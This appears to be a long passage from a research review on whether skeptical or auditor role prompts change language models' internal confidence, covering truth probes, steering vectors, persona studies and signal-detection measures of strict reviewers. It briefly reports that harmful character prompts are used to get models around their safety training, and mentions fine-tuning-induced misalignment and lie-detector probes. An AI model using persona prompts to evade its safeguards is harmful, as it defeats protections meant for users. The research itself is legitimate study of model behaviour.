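Suppose a network has only two activations, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The accuracy probe reads only x₁ and the confidence probe reads only x₂, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0, but the correlation between their readings is 0.8, so when one reading is high, the other usually is too.

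The general formula for the correlation includes Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together:

corr = (w_aᵀ Σ w_c) / √((w_aᵀ Σ w_a)(w_cᵀ Σ w_c))

The cosine leaves out Σ, so it can also be well above zero when two probes' readings are uncorrelated. With the same two activations, this happens for probes with weights (1, 0) and (0.8, −1), whose cosine is 0.62.

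Steering vectors built from average differences can be nearly parallel even when the probe weights are orthogonal. In the example, questions with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, so subtracting the average for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones gives a vector along (0.8, 1). The same method for accuracy gives a vector along (1, 0.8), and the cosine between the two is 0.98. Steering along (0.8, 1) would raise the accuracy reading by 0.8 for every 1 it added to the confidence reading.

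Researchers have described this problem in real models. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that a fitted probe tilts away from features that would interfere with its prediction, so its weights can differ from the average difference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can represent a feature along a direction almost orthogonal to the one that reads it.

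*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the plain cosine with the formula that includes Σ, known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lay in fewer than 100, so the dimensions that hardly mattered added a lot of noise to the plain cosine. In predicting a truth probe's AUROC on a new kind of data, the Mahalanobis version explained 98 percent of the variance and the plain cosine explained 56 percent. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to more models and subjects and proved why it holds under certain conditions.

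### What the subspace analyses add

Two orthogonal probes could still share information, and Miao and Ungar address this in an appendix. For accuracy and for stated confidence, they fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another to what was left, repeating this until they had ten directions for each.

This procedure would detect the overlap in the two-activation example. After it removed (0, 1), x₁ would still explain 64 percent of the variance in stated confidence, so the next round would add (1, 0), the accuracy probe's direction, to the confidence directions.

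In the real models, the two sets of directions were about as far apart as random ones, with an average angle of 76 to 80 degrees. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power, while removing the ten confidence directions left it with almost none. The accuracy directions explained at most 5.6 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Across all layers, the highest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was 0.40.

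This is much stronger evidence than the cosine, and it makes a hidden correlation of 0.8 very unlikely, but a weaker link is still possible. Removing the confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's explanatory power by up to 28 percent. The accuracy directions alone also accounted for only 17 to 28 percent of the variance in accuracy, and such a noisy measure will correlate weakly with almost anything.

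More simply, we should expect nearly unrelated probe readings when a model's ratings barely follow its accuracy. If one probe predicts accuracy well and another predicts stated confidence well, their readings will be about as closely related as accuracy and stated confidence are. The more important finding is that the activations predict accuracy when the ratings largely don't.

The researchers then read the accuracy probe for each mathematics problem and chose the steering strength that would move the rating to match the probe's estimate. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. SteerConf, which combines answers from cautious and confident prompts, lowered the error in Mistral and Qwen but raised it to 46.3 in Llama. Prompts can therefore change stated confidence a lot without making it better calibrated. In the probe-based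 method, the researchers connected the accuracy estimate to the rating themselves, so the result doesn't show that a skeptical prompt would connect the two.

### When the model has to solve the problem too

Asking the model for a solution as well as a confidence rating changed how its confidence and accuracy directions were related. This time Miao and Ungar computed the directions from average differences instead of probe weights. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine was negative in all layers and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

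They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of a hard problem registers in the network as a sign that it is doing well. But the joint prompt has the model give its rating first, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem must have caused the change.

A negative cosine also doesn't prove that the network uses a sign of failure as a sign of confidence, because an average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of questions. If the joint prompt led the model to give high ratings to long problems, and long problems were harder, that alone would make the cosine negative.

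Auditors usually must give a verdict and a confidence level in the same response, which is closer to the joint prompt, so we can't assume that results from the rating-only prompt apply to them.

### Why other studies find real self-evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence draws on an evaluation stored just after the answer, which contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This seems to conflict with the idea that stated confidence doesn't depend on the network's internal information. The size of their main model, Gemma 3 27B, which is several times larger, may partly explain this. But they also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, whose ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65, so size can't explain everything.

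The timing of the rating probably matters more. Gemma rated a finished answer, whereas Miao and Ungar asked models to predict whether they could solve a problem. Gemma's activations just before the answer explained only about 20 percent of the variance in its later rating, while those just after the answer explained about 75 percent. A model asked for a prediction has to give its rating before it has evaluated an answer.

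The two findings are also compatible, because a model can evaluate an answer and still judge it poorly. Kumaran later compared how much ratings and option probabilities help predict whether an answer is correct. In models without written reasoning, option probabilities alone accounted for 42 to 87 percent of the explained variance, and the ratings typically added about 2 percent. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the direction that predicted whether the model would stand by its answer was also nearly orthogonal to the direction that predicted correctness. As in the two-activation example, we can't infer from that angle alone how closely readings along the two directions are related.

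Some evidence connects stated confidence to a broader internal signal. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B, found using data from outside mathematics and coding, that seems to track whether a task is going well. The model answered 455 problems from a mathematics competition and was then asked many times whether each answer was correct. Activations along this direction, recorded before it replied, separated the problems where it usually answered yes from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. The pattern reversed when the model was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the direction doesn't simply make it say yes. However, the direction tracks the model's reports of its success, which may differ from its actual success.

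### A direction that controls hedging

Auditors mostly express doubt in words. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls hedging. They told models to hedge when unsure and had another model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They took the average activation for the questions answered with the most doubt and subtracted the average for those answered most firmly. Adding this vector made Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A vector built from TriviaQA also worked on two other sets of questions.

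In one example, moderate steering made Llama hedge without changing its answer. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, Llama correctly named the Harlem River. With moderate steering, it wrote, "I'm not certain about the third river," but still named the Harlem River. With stronger steering, it said it couldn't verify the name and gave no answer.

In the moderate case, readers couldn't tell from the hedge whether the answer was still available to the model. A skeptical role might work the same way, but this example doesn't show whether the model's internal confidence also fell. The vector comes from comparing different questions, so it may reflect how hard or obscure the subject is as well as a tendency to hedge. Miao and Ungar avoid this problem by comparing within questions, but their vector was tested on numerical ratings.

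Ji and colleagues also compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Averaged over three question sets, the correlation was 0.34 in Llama 8B, 0.28 in Mistral and 0.32 in Qwen, but 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. Hedging may be more informative in larger models, although part of the difference could come from how the models refuse to answer.

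Ten refusals from a model all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is zero even though they express the greatest possible doubt. Llama 8B refused 43 percent of the PopQA questions, where its correlation was only 0.05, and 5 percent of the TriviaQA questions, where the correlation was 0.59. An auditor that always answers "not established" would cause the same problem. It would score as completely certain on this measure, so its doubts would look unfounded even if it didn't know the answer.

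The researchers then used the vector to add doubt only where semantic entropy was higher than the doubt the model had expressed. In Llama 8B, this raised the average correlation from 0.34 to 0.55 and cut confident wrong answers from 32 to 22 percent of questions. Refusals rose from 19 to 28 percent.

Adding random vectors to the same answers also reduced confident errors. This accounted for 3.2 points of the 4.3-point reduction on TriviaQA, but only 5.0 points of the 14.0-point reduction on NQ-Open. The hedging vector therefore has its own effect, but some of the improvement comes from disturbing answers that were already likely to be wrong. The experiment shows that hedges can follow uncertainty more closely when something outside the model determines where they go.

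### Confidence and commitment in reasoning models

Reasoning models often propose an answer, doubt it and check again before they finish. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in three 32-billion-parameter models. The models considered only one answer in about 87 percent of their responses, yet they proposed an answer about eight times on average.

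At each proposal, the researchers added a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, then built a confidence direction from average differences based on these ratings. They built a commitment direction by comparing the final proposals, after which the model stopped, with earlier ones. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.028, so they appear unrelated by angle alone.

Steering had different results. The table shows the difference between steering up and steering down in the model's confidence rating and in the chance that its next word would signal a change of course (such as "Wait" or "But").

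| Model | Change of course: commitment direction | Change of course: confidence direction | Rating: commitment direction | Rating: confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 points | 58.5 points | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.1 points | 64.5 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 81.4 points | 74.4 points | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction affected backtracking about as much as the direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on ratings. Two nearly orthogonal directions can therefore influence the same behavior, so the angle between them is a limited guide to their effects. It is also limited because Cheng and colleagues built the directions from activations at different tokens.

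They also found that the low end of the confidence direction in Olmo made words such as "questionable" more likely, and the high end made "flawless" more likely. The commitment direction mostly affected words that steer the text, such as "However" and "But", which could explain why that direction changed the model's next word without changing its ratings.

Wording can also affect what the model does next. When the researchers replaced final proposals with hedged sentences containing the same answer, the chance that the next word would signal a change of course rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models. In Qwen 3, a neutral replacement raised it by only 9.5 points. A role prompt that at first changes only an auditor's style may therefore lead it to recheck a claim it would otherwise have accepted, and the recheck could change its confidence.

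## Does playing a role change what the model represents as true?

A skeptical role might make a model less sure of a claim, and its extra hedges would then match its confidence. Researchers have looked for this kind of change by giving models roles whose holders would get some facts wrong, such as historical figures, conspiracy theorists and mystics, then checking whether the models' activations still separate true statements from false ones. The results depend on how the researchers get the model to play the role and which probe they use to read the activations.

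Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black ran the most detailed of these tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

### Falsehoods Darwin would have believed

For each character, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" but rejected the claim that sound travels faster than light (the second example is invented for illustration). Both statements are false, so a probe that tracks only present-day truth should score them about equally. If playing Darwin changes what the network represents as true,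 only the aether claim's score should rise.

Their truth probe was a linear probe fitted on 800 true and 800 false factual statements. It reads the residual stream at the last token of a statement. To compare different versions of a model, the researchers rescaled each probe's score s:

t = (s − mean score of false statements) / (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements)

A typical false statement then has t = 0 and a typical true one has t = 1.

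The researchers created the characters in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the person's era, style and knowledge. Another put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context without naming the person. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

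For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

Prompting was enough to produce the character. When the researchers asked the prompted model for its name, birthplace or occupation, it answered as the character every time. The fine-tuned model did so 98 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the model would stand by the character's false beliefs. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it earlier, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first model defended the claim.

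| Training | Rise in represented truth (0 to 1) | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the role | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the role made the model fluent in character but hardly changed the probe's reading. After fine-tuning, falsehoods that the character believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character would also have accepted. When challenged on a claim, the model often withdrew it while still speaking as the character. When the model was only prompted to play the role, it defended the character's beliefs even less often.

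The three rises in the table don't measure quite the same thing. The 0.05 is the rise for believed falsehoods from before training to after. The 0.124 is how much more believed falsehoods rose than matched ones at layer 30. The same comparison at layer 56 gives 0.201, and ordinary fine-tuning shows no clear effect there. The layer-56 figure is probably more reliable, because the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text performed no better than chance at layer 30 once the statements were in chat format.

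Even at layer 56, the result for character training depends on the probe. The 0.201 comes from a probe retrained on the new model's activations. The original model's probe gives only 0.04, but keeping its direction and recalculating the two ends of the scale gives 0.39. All three values are positive, so the sign of the effect is more certain than its size.

In the emergent misalignment results, the 0.28 rise is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56 percent figure covers all 13 categories of falsehood in the test, and the average rise across those was only about 0.11. For ordinary factual falsehoods the rise was 0.01, yet the model defended those at a high rate too. A model can therefore defend a claim without any sign that it has come to represent the claim as true.

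### Why a raw gap of 0.86 is small

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap" of 0.86 for prompting, which looks much larger than the 0.28 for emergent misalignment. But the 0.86 is in raw probe scores, before any rescaling. These have no fixed ends, so 1 does not mean true. The gap is

G = (change in score of believed falsehoods) − (change in score of matched falsehoods)

G can be positive even if both scores fall, and that is what happened where the study gives a breakdown, at layer 30:

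| Kind of statement | Change in raw score under the role prompt |
|---|---|
| Simple truths from any era | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| Falsehoods the character would have rejected | −1.88 |
| Modern truths | −1.73 |
| Truths the character would have accepted | −1.61 |
| Falsehoods the character would have believed | −0.91 |

Here G is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. It is positive because the prompt lowered the scores of the character's false beliefs less than it lowered everything else, not because it moved them toward the truth. The effect is selective, since G was positive for all 15 characters at layer 56, but the believed falsehoods still scored close to the matched falsehoods.

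In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the raw gap with 32 biographical examples in the context was 1.18, but the rescaled gap was only 0.033. The rescaled gap for a role prompt was also 0.033, and it was positive for only nine of the 15 characters. Raw scales can differ between models, so we can't convert Llama's 0.86 directly, but a large raw gap can accompany a small change in represented truth.

Some of the gap also depends little on the particular character. In Llama, the raw gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with 32 biographical facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about other historical people, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts.

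Given this general fall in scores, a lower truth-probe score for the hand-washing claim under an auditor prompt wouldn't by itself show that the model had come to doubt the claim. Playing Darwin or Curie lowered the scores of simple truths by even more, and neither role calls for doubting them. A study of auditor prompts needs a control role that isn't skeptical, just as Zhang and colleagues needed irrelevant remarks to interpret the effect of insults.

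### What a truth probe leaves out

None of the characters was a critic. Darwin comes closest, because his prompt described him as "Modest, hedging on speculation" and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. That description also complicates the challenge test, since a cautious naturalist might soften a claim under pressure because of his manner. The researchers scored hedged replies such as "it's complex" separately from defenses, but reported only the rate of defense.

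The probe was also trained to separate true statements from false ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean high confidence. An auditor mostly deals with claims whose truth is unsettled. The model could become less sure that a drug works without the claim's score moving toward those of clearly false statements.

The score may also reflect how plausible or familiar a statement is. The researchers partly address this by showing that the truth probe is nearly orthogonal to one that separates believed from rejected falsehoods, but nearly orthogonal probes can still give correlated readings. Better evidence is that the truth probe gave the two kinds of falsehood similar scores, −1.10 and −0.97, before the model had any role. The scores were somewhat related to behavior. The fine-tuned characters defended statements about 7 percent of the time when the score was one standard deviation below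 average, and 27 percent of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

### Do truth probes still work under a persona?

If a probe fails when a model plays a persona, we can't tell from that failure whether the persona changed what the model represents as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, they collected a correct answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used only questions that the ordinary assistant consistently answered correctly, so the model had the relevant knowledge.

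In the original data, every false answer came with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes then failed to separate the true answer from the false one.

The researchers built three further tests to find out why. In one, they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. In the last, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but was not instructed to voice it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

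This is a particular problem for studies of critics. A model told to find faults complies by objecting to claims, so a probe that partly measures compliance could give an objection a high truth score whether or not the claim is sound. A probe that partly measures likelihood would have a similar bias, because the role makes objections more likely.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including cases where the correct answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and gave the best separation of true and false answers under the characters. For these clear-cut facts, then, information about the assistant's usual answer was still present in the activations while the model played someone who would deny it. This supports the character account, which separates what the model represents about a claim from what the character would think.

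They also criticize Sturgeon and colleagues for putting the false statements in the user's message instead of having the model generate them, which leaves open whether the model would have made those claims itself. Moving the statements into the model's own turn didn't significantly change Sturgeon and colleagues' results. This addresses the objection about where the statements appeared, but the model still hadn't generated them.

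### When a conversation reverses the signal

Longer role-play can have a much larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. After each turn of a conversation, they gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in. Their measure was

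margin = Σ [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

A positive margin means the direction still separates right answers from wrong ones. A negative margin means it ranks them backwards.

They knew that such a direction might instead track which answer fits the situation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly, the margin of their first version reversed. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled by what was true, to get a direction that this instruction wouldn't reverse.

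Even this direction reversed during role-play. In one scripted conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the margin on questions about chakras was negative, and accuracy on them had fallen from 78 percent to zero. The margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin on questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

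These results appear to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose role prompts mostly did not change what the model represented as true. The length and form of the role-play may explain the difference. In the chakra conversation, the model seemed to have made the claims itself in many earlier messages. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write openly fictional science fiction, the margins changed much less. An instruction to play Darwin may be more like an explicit story. But the two studies also used different models, topics and probes, and the opposite-day training may not have removed every trace of what the model was about to say. Writing several pages of objections as an auditor may be more like the chakra conversation than the Darwin prompt.

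One follow-up test cast the model as a critic of its own answers. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a message saying the model had been "undergoing evaluation" and asking it to report anything problematic in its answers. In the scripted reply, the model criticized its earlier claims. The margin on chakra questions then moved substantially, but not fully, back toward the facts. Unexpectedly, the margin on general science questions shrank, though accuracy on them stayed at about 95 percent.

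Lampinen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that criticizing its own answers might make the model less confident afterwards. If they are right, this would be a clear case of a role lowering internal confidence without changing the answers. But the smaller margin comes from one conversation and could have other causes. The extra exchange may have moved the activations away from the texts on which the researchers fitted the direction, so that it separated the answers less well. The model was also told that its own previous answers were bad, which gave it a reason to distrust itself that an auditor of someone else's claim would not have.

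### Vectors for skeptics and judges

Steering can put a model into a role without an instruction in the text. The usual method starts from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference book, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated process produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then takes the difference between their average activations as the steering vector. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to monitor and change traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up.

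Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method to 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They prompted three models to play each role, collected 1,200 responses per role, discarded those that didn't fit, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average activation of the ordinary assistant:

v_assistant = mean(default assistant) − mean(all roles)

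This Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its usual character. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or life story, and strong steering often produced mystical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made them less likely to comply with prompts that used a harmful character to get around their safety training.

Evaluators, reviewers, examiners and analysts were near the assistant end, while bards, tricksters and ghosts were at the other end. Asking a model to play a reviewer may therefore change it much less, at least along this axis, than asking it to play a ghost or a mystic. The reversals in the chakra conversation may not occur when a model plays an auditor.

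Lu and colleagues measured accuracy only for a method that keeps the model near the assistant end. When the activations' component along the axis falls below a set minimum, the method raises it to that minimum. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. These results don't show how moving a model toward a critical role affects its accuracy.

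Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, come closer, because they steered with the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors from Lu and colleagues' collection. Each test question gave a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and asked the model to choose between two answers, one of which matched it. The researchers measured

L = ln p(answer that agrees with the user) − ln p(other answer)

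| Vector added | Gemma 2 27B: change in L | Gemma: change in agreement | Qwen 3 32B: change in L | Qwen: change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Random vectors (average) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

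Without steering, L averaged 1.01 in Gemma, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73 for the agreeing answer if there are only two possible answers. The Skeptic vector lowered L to 0.30, a probability of about 0.57. So a direction taken from skeptical role-play can change answer probabilities as well as wording. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the effects of random vectors varied so widely that any disturbance of that size may explain part of the change.

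The questions were matters of philosophical opinion, and L measures agreement with the user, so this change is not necessarily a loss of confidence in a fact. The same fall would appear if the model stopped deferring to users without changing its own view of the issue.

The researchers also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it answered all 16 correctly, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, three responses gave no clear answer. The test is small, so even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate as high as 17 percent. The results also don't include answer probabilities, so they wouldn't show a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 on every fact.

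In some of the sample responses, only the wording changed. When a user said that water is a chemical element, the unsteered model and the Skeptic version both corrected the mistake, but the Skeptic version began with "I must respectfully disagree". On a question about the philosopher John Locke, the unsteered version of Gemma agreed with the user, while the Skeptic version used the same phrase. Yet both versions made the same choice when they had to pick between the two answers. These are selected examples, but they show how a skeptical vector can change the register without changing the model's choice.

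Role names are also an unreliable guide to what a vector does. Steering toward the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced agreement in Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it in Qwen. *Persona Matters* (2026) used trait vectors to steer models writing short answers for school exams. It found almost no effect on the quality of factual science answers, even for the traits that had the largest effects elsewhere.

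In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) averaged the activations of two small Llama models playing five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and five who resist flattery, including a critic and a skeptic. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most, and the main one cleanly separated the two groups. Probes that used only the top three directions often worked better on unfamiliar datasets than probes that used all the activations. These probes detected sycophancy, and a similar set detected deception, but neither measured accuracy or confidence.

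None of these steering experiments tracked the output of a truth or correctness probe while adding a critic's vector. That measurement is also missing for the confidence vector that Miao and Ungar built from cautious prompts.

### Does the model become less confident?

A role prompt alone probably does little to change a model's estimate of the truth of facts it knows well. In the earlier hand-washing example, changed confidence alone could explain the auditor's extra hedging only if internal uncertainty rose from 0.04 to 0.80. The truth probe's scores are not measures of uncertainty, but a change that large should be visible in them, and prompting a model to be Darwin produced no change close to that size. A skeptical prompt could have a stronger effect than a historical one, since it concerns how to judge evidence, but changed confidence alone now looks unlikely to explain the extra hedging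 about well-known facts.

The account is more plausible when a role lasts for many turns or the auditor writes out its objections. The signal can change sharply in such cases, as it did in the chakra and consciousness conversations. The account is also more plausible for claims the model was unsure of from the start, which the studies with characters mostly left out.

Answer probabilities alone can't settle the question, because a role can lower them without changing what the model represents about the claim. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering and examples in the prompt as two ways of changing the model's belief about which persona c should be speaking:

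log-odds of c given the text = log-odds of c beforehand + log-likelihood ratio of the text

In their model, steering changes the first term and examples in the prompt add to the second. The model's predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to "Yes" and "No" on questions about what a persona would say. The belief that changes is about who is speaking, and the study included no questions about facts.

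The same idea can be applied to the hand-washing claim. Suppose the ordinary assistant would call it true with a probability of 0.95 and a skeptical auditor with a probability of 0.55. If the prompt gives the auditor a weight of 0.8, the probability of "true" is

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63

The assistant's estimate is still 0.95, and only the auditor's weight has changed. Yet the answer probability has fallen by 0.32 and repeated samples would disagree more often, so internal confidence is lower by both measures. The changed-confidence and character accounts therefore predict the same answer probabilities, and only a measure that can still recover the assistant's estimate under the role could distinguish them.

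Comparing the token probabilities of whole responses would be even harder to interpret. *The Confident Liar* (2026) sets up such a comparison between agents that argue for an answer and auditors that challenge it, keeping everything except the role description as similar as possible. An auditor that raises unusual alternatives will tend to write less predictable text, so its token probabilities could fall even if it is just as sure of the original answer.

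## Do critic and auditor roles doubt the right claims?

People who ask a model to play a critic usually want it to doubt the claims that are wrong. Researchers can test whether it does without looking inside the model, by giving it some texts that contain known errors and some that don't. The results are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because a model can be unsure of a claim that is true. But if a critic doubts right and wrong claims equally often, its doubts are unlikely to follow any internal signal that tells them apart.

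### Its own answer or someone else's text

When a model criticizes its own answer, the relevant internal confidence is how sure it is that the answer is right. When it reviews someone else's text, it may have no answer of its own, so the relevant confidence is how sure it is that the text is wrong. It can be very sure of that without knowing the right answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six open models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. A model in a critic role may therefore catch mistakes in other people's writing but miss the same mistakes in its own.

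### Sensitivity and criterion

Let H be the share of wrong claims that a critic flags and F the share of right claims that it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), which come from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the critic flags right and wrong claims equally often. A positive c means the critic flags a claim only on strong evidence of error, and a negative c means it flags claims readily.

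In an invented example, a model with no role flags 30 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of right ones. When given a critic role, it flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 60 percent of the right ones.

| | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Critic | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

The critic catches far more errors than the model does with no role, but it is worse at telling wrong claims from correct ones. If 20 of 100 claims are wrong, the model with no role flags 14 claims, of which 6 (43 percent) are wrong. The critic flags 64, of which 16 (25 percent) are wrong, so a flag from the critic is weaker evidence of an error.

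The fall in d′ should be interpreted cautiously because the formula assumes that the apparent evidence of error varies as much among wrong claims as among right ones. Some errors are glaring and others subtle, so the evidence may vary more among wrong claims. If it varied 12 percent more, a change of criterion alone would produce both rows of the table. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the two spreads separately.

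### What happens when reviewers are told to be strict

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental results close to the invented numbers. In the experiment, 12 models judged 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models saw each hypothesis and experimental plan but not the results. A standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, while an "aggressive" prompt told the models to call a proposal unsound unless the idea and design were clearly strong.

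The table shows how often the models called proposals unsound, first under the standard prompt and then under the aggressive one. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unsound proposals flagged | Sound proposals flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% → 72% | 3% → 34% | 1.33 → 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% → 94% | 5% → 81% | 1.30 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% → 76% | 2% → 40% | 1.22 → 0.98 |
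| GPT-4o | 6% → 87% | 1% → 75% | 0.69 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 27% → 96% | 9% → 83% | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% → 100% | 25% → 100% | 1.04 → 0 |
| Mean rates, 12 models | 26% → 80% | 8% → 64% | 0.75 → 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 was one of the better judges under the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal under the aggressive one, so its verdicts carried no information. GPT-5.4 mini did nearly the same. d′ fell by about 0.2 or more in seven of the other ten models and hardly changed in the remaining three.

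Strictness clearly moved the models' criterion, but it is less certain that it also made them worse judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a change of criterion alone would explain the whole fall from 1.30 to 0.70 if the evidence of error varied 31 percent more among unsound proposals than among sound ones. Either way, strictness did not help the models tell good proposals from bad.

The labels are also imperfect because Ho and colleagues took them from the soundness scores of conference reviewers, who had read the full papers, including the results. Twelve researchers also judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65 percent of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The aggressive prompt also isn't a pure role prompt, because unlike "You are a skeptical auditor", it specifies which verdict to give in doubtful cases.

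Other kinds of prompt also mainly change the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. An auditor prompt may work partly by raising the expected rate of errors, since people rarely request an audit of something they think has none. Lowering the criterion is reasonable when more errors are expected, but it doesn't help the model locate them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests. The cautious prompt that Kumaran tested had much the same effect on models' decisions to withhold their own answers.

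The criterion can shift even when the audit instruction stays the same. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models audit mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. The models reported errors in 18.5, 23.2 and 69.1 percent of them. The researchers checked 50 of these false alarms by hand and found that 41 were simply wrong rather than defensible quibbles.

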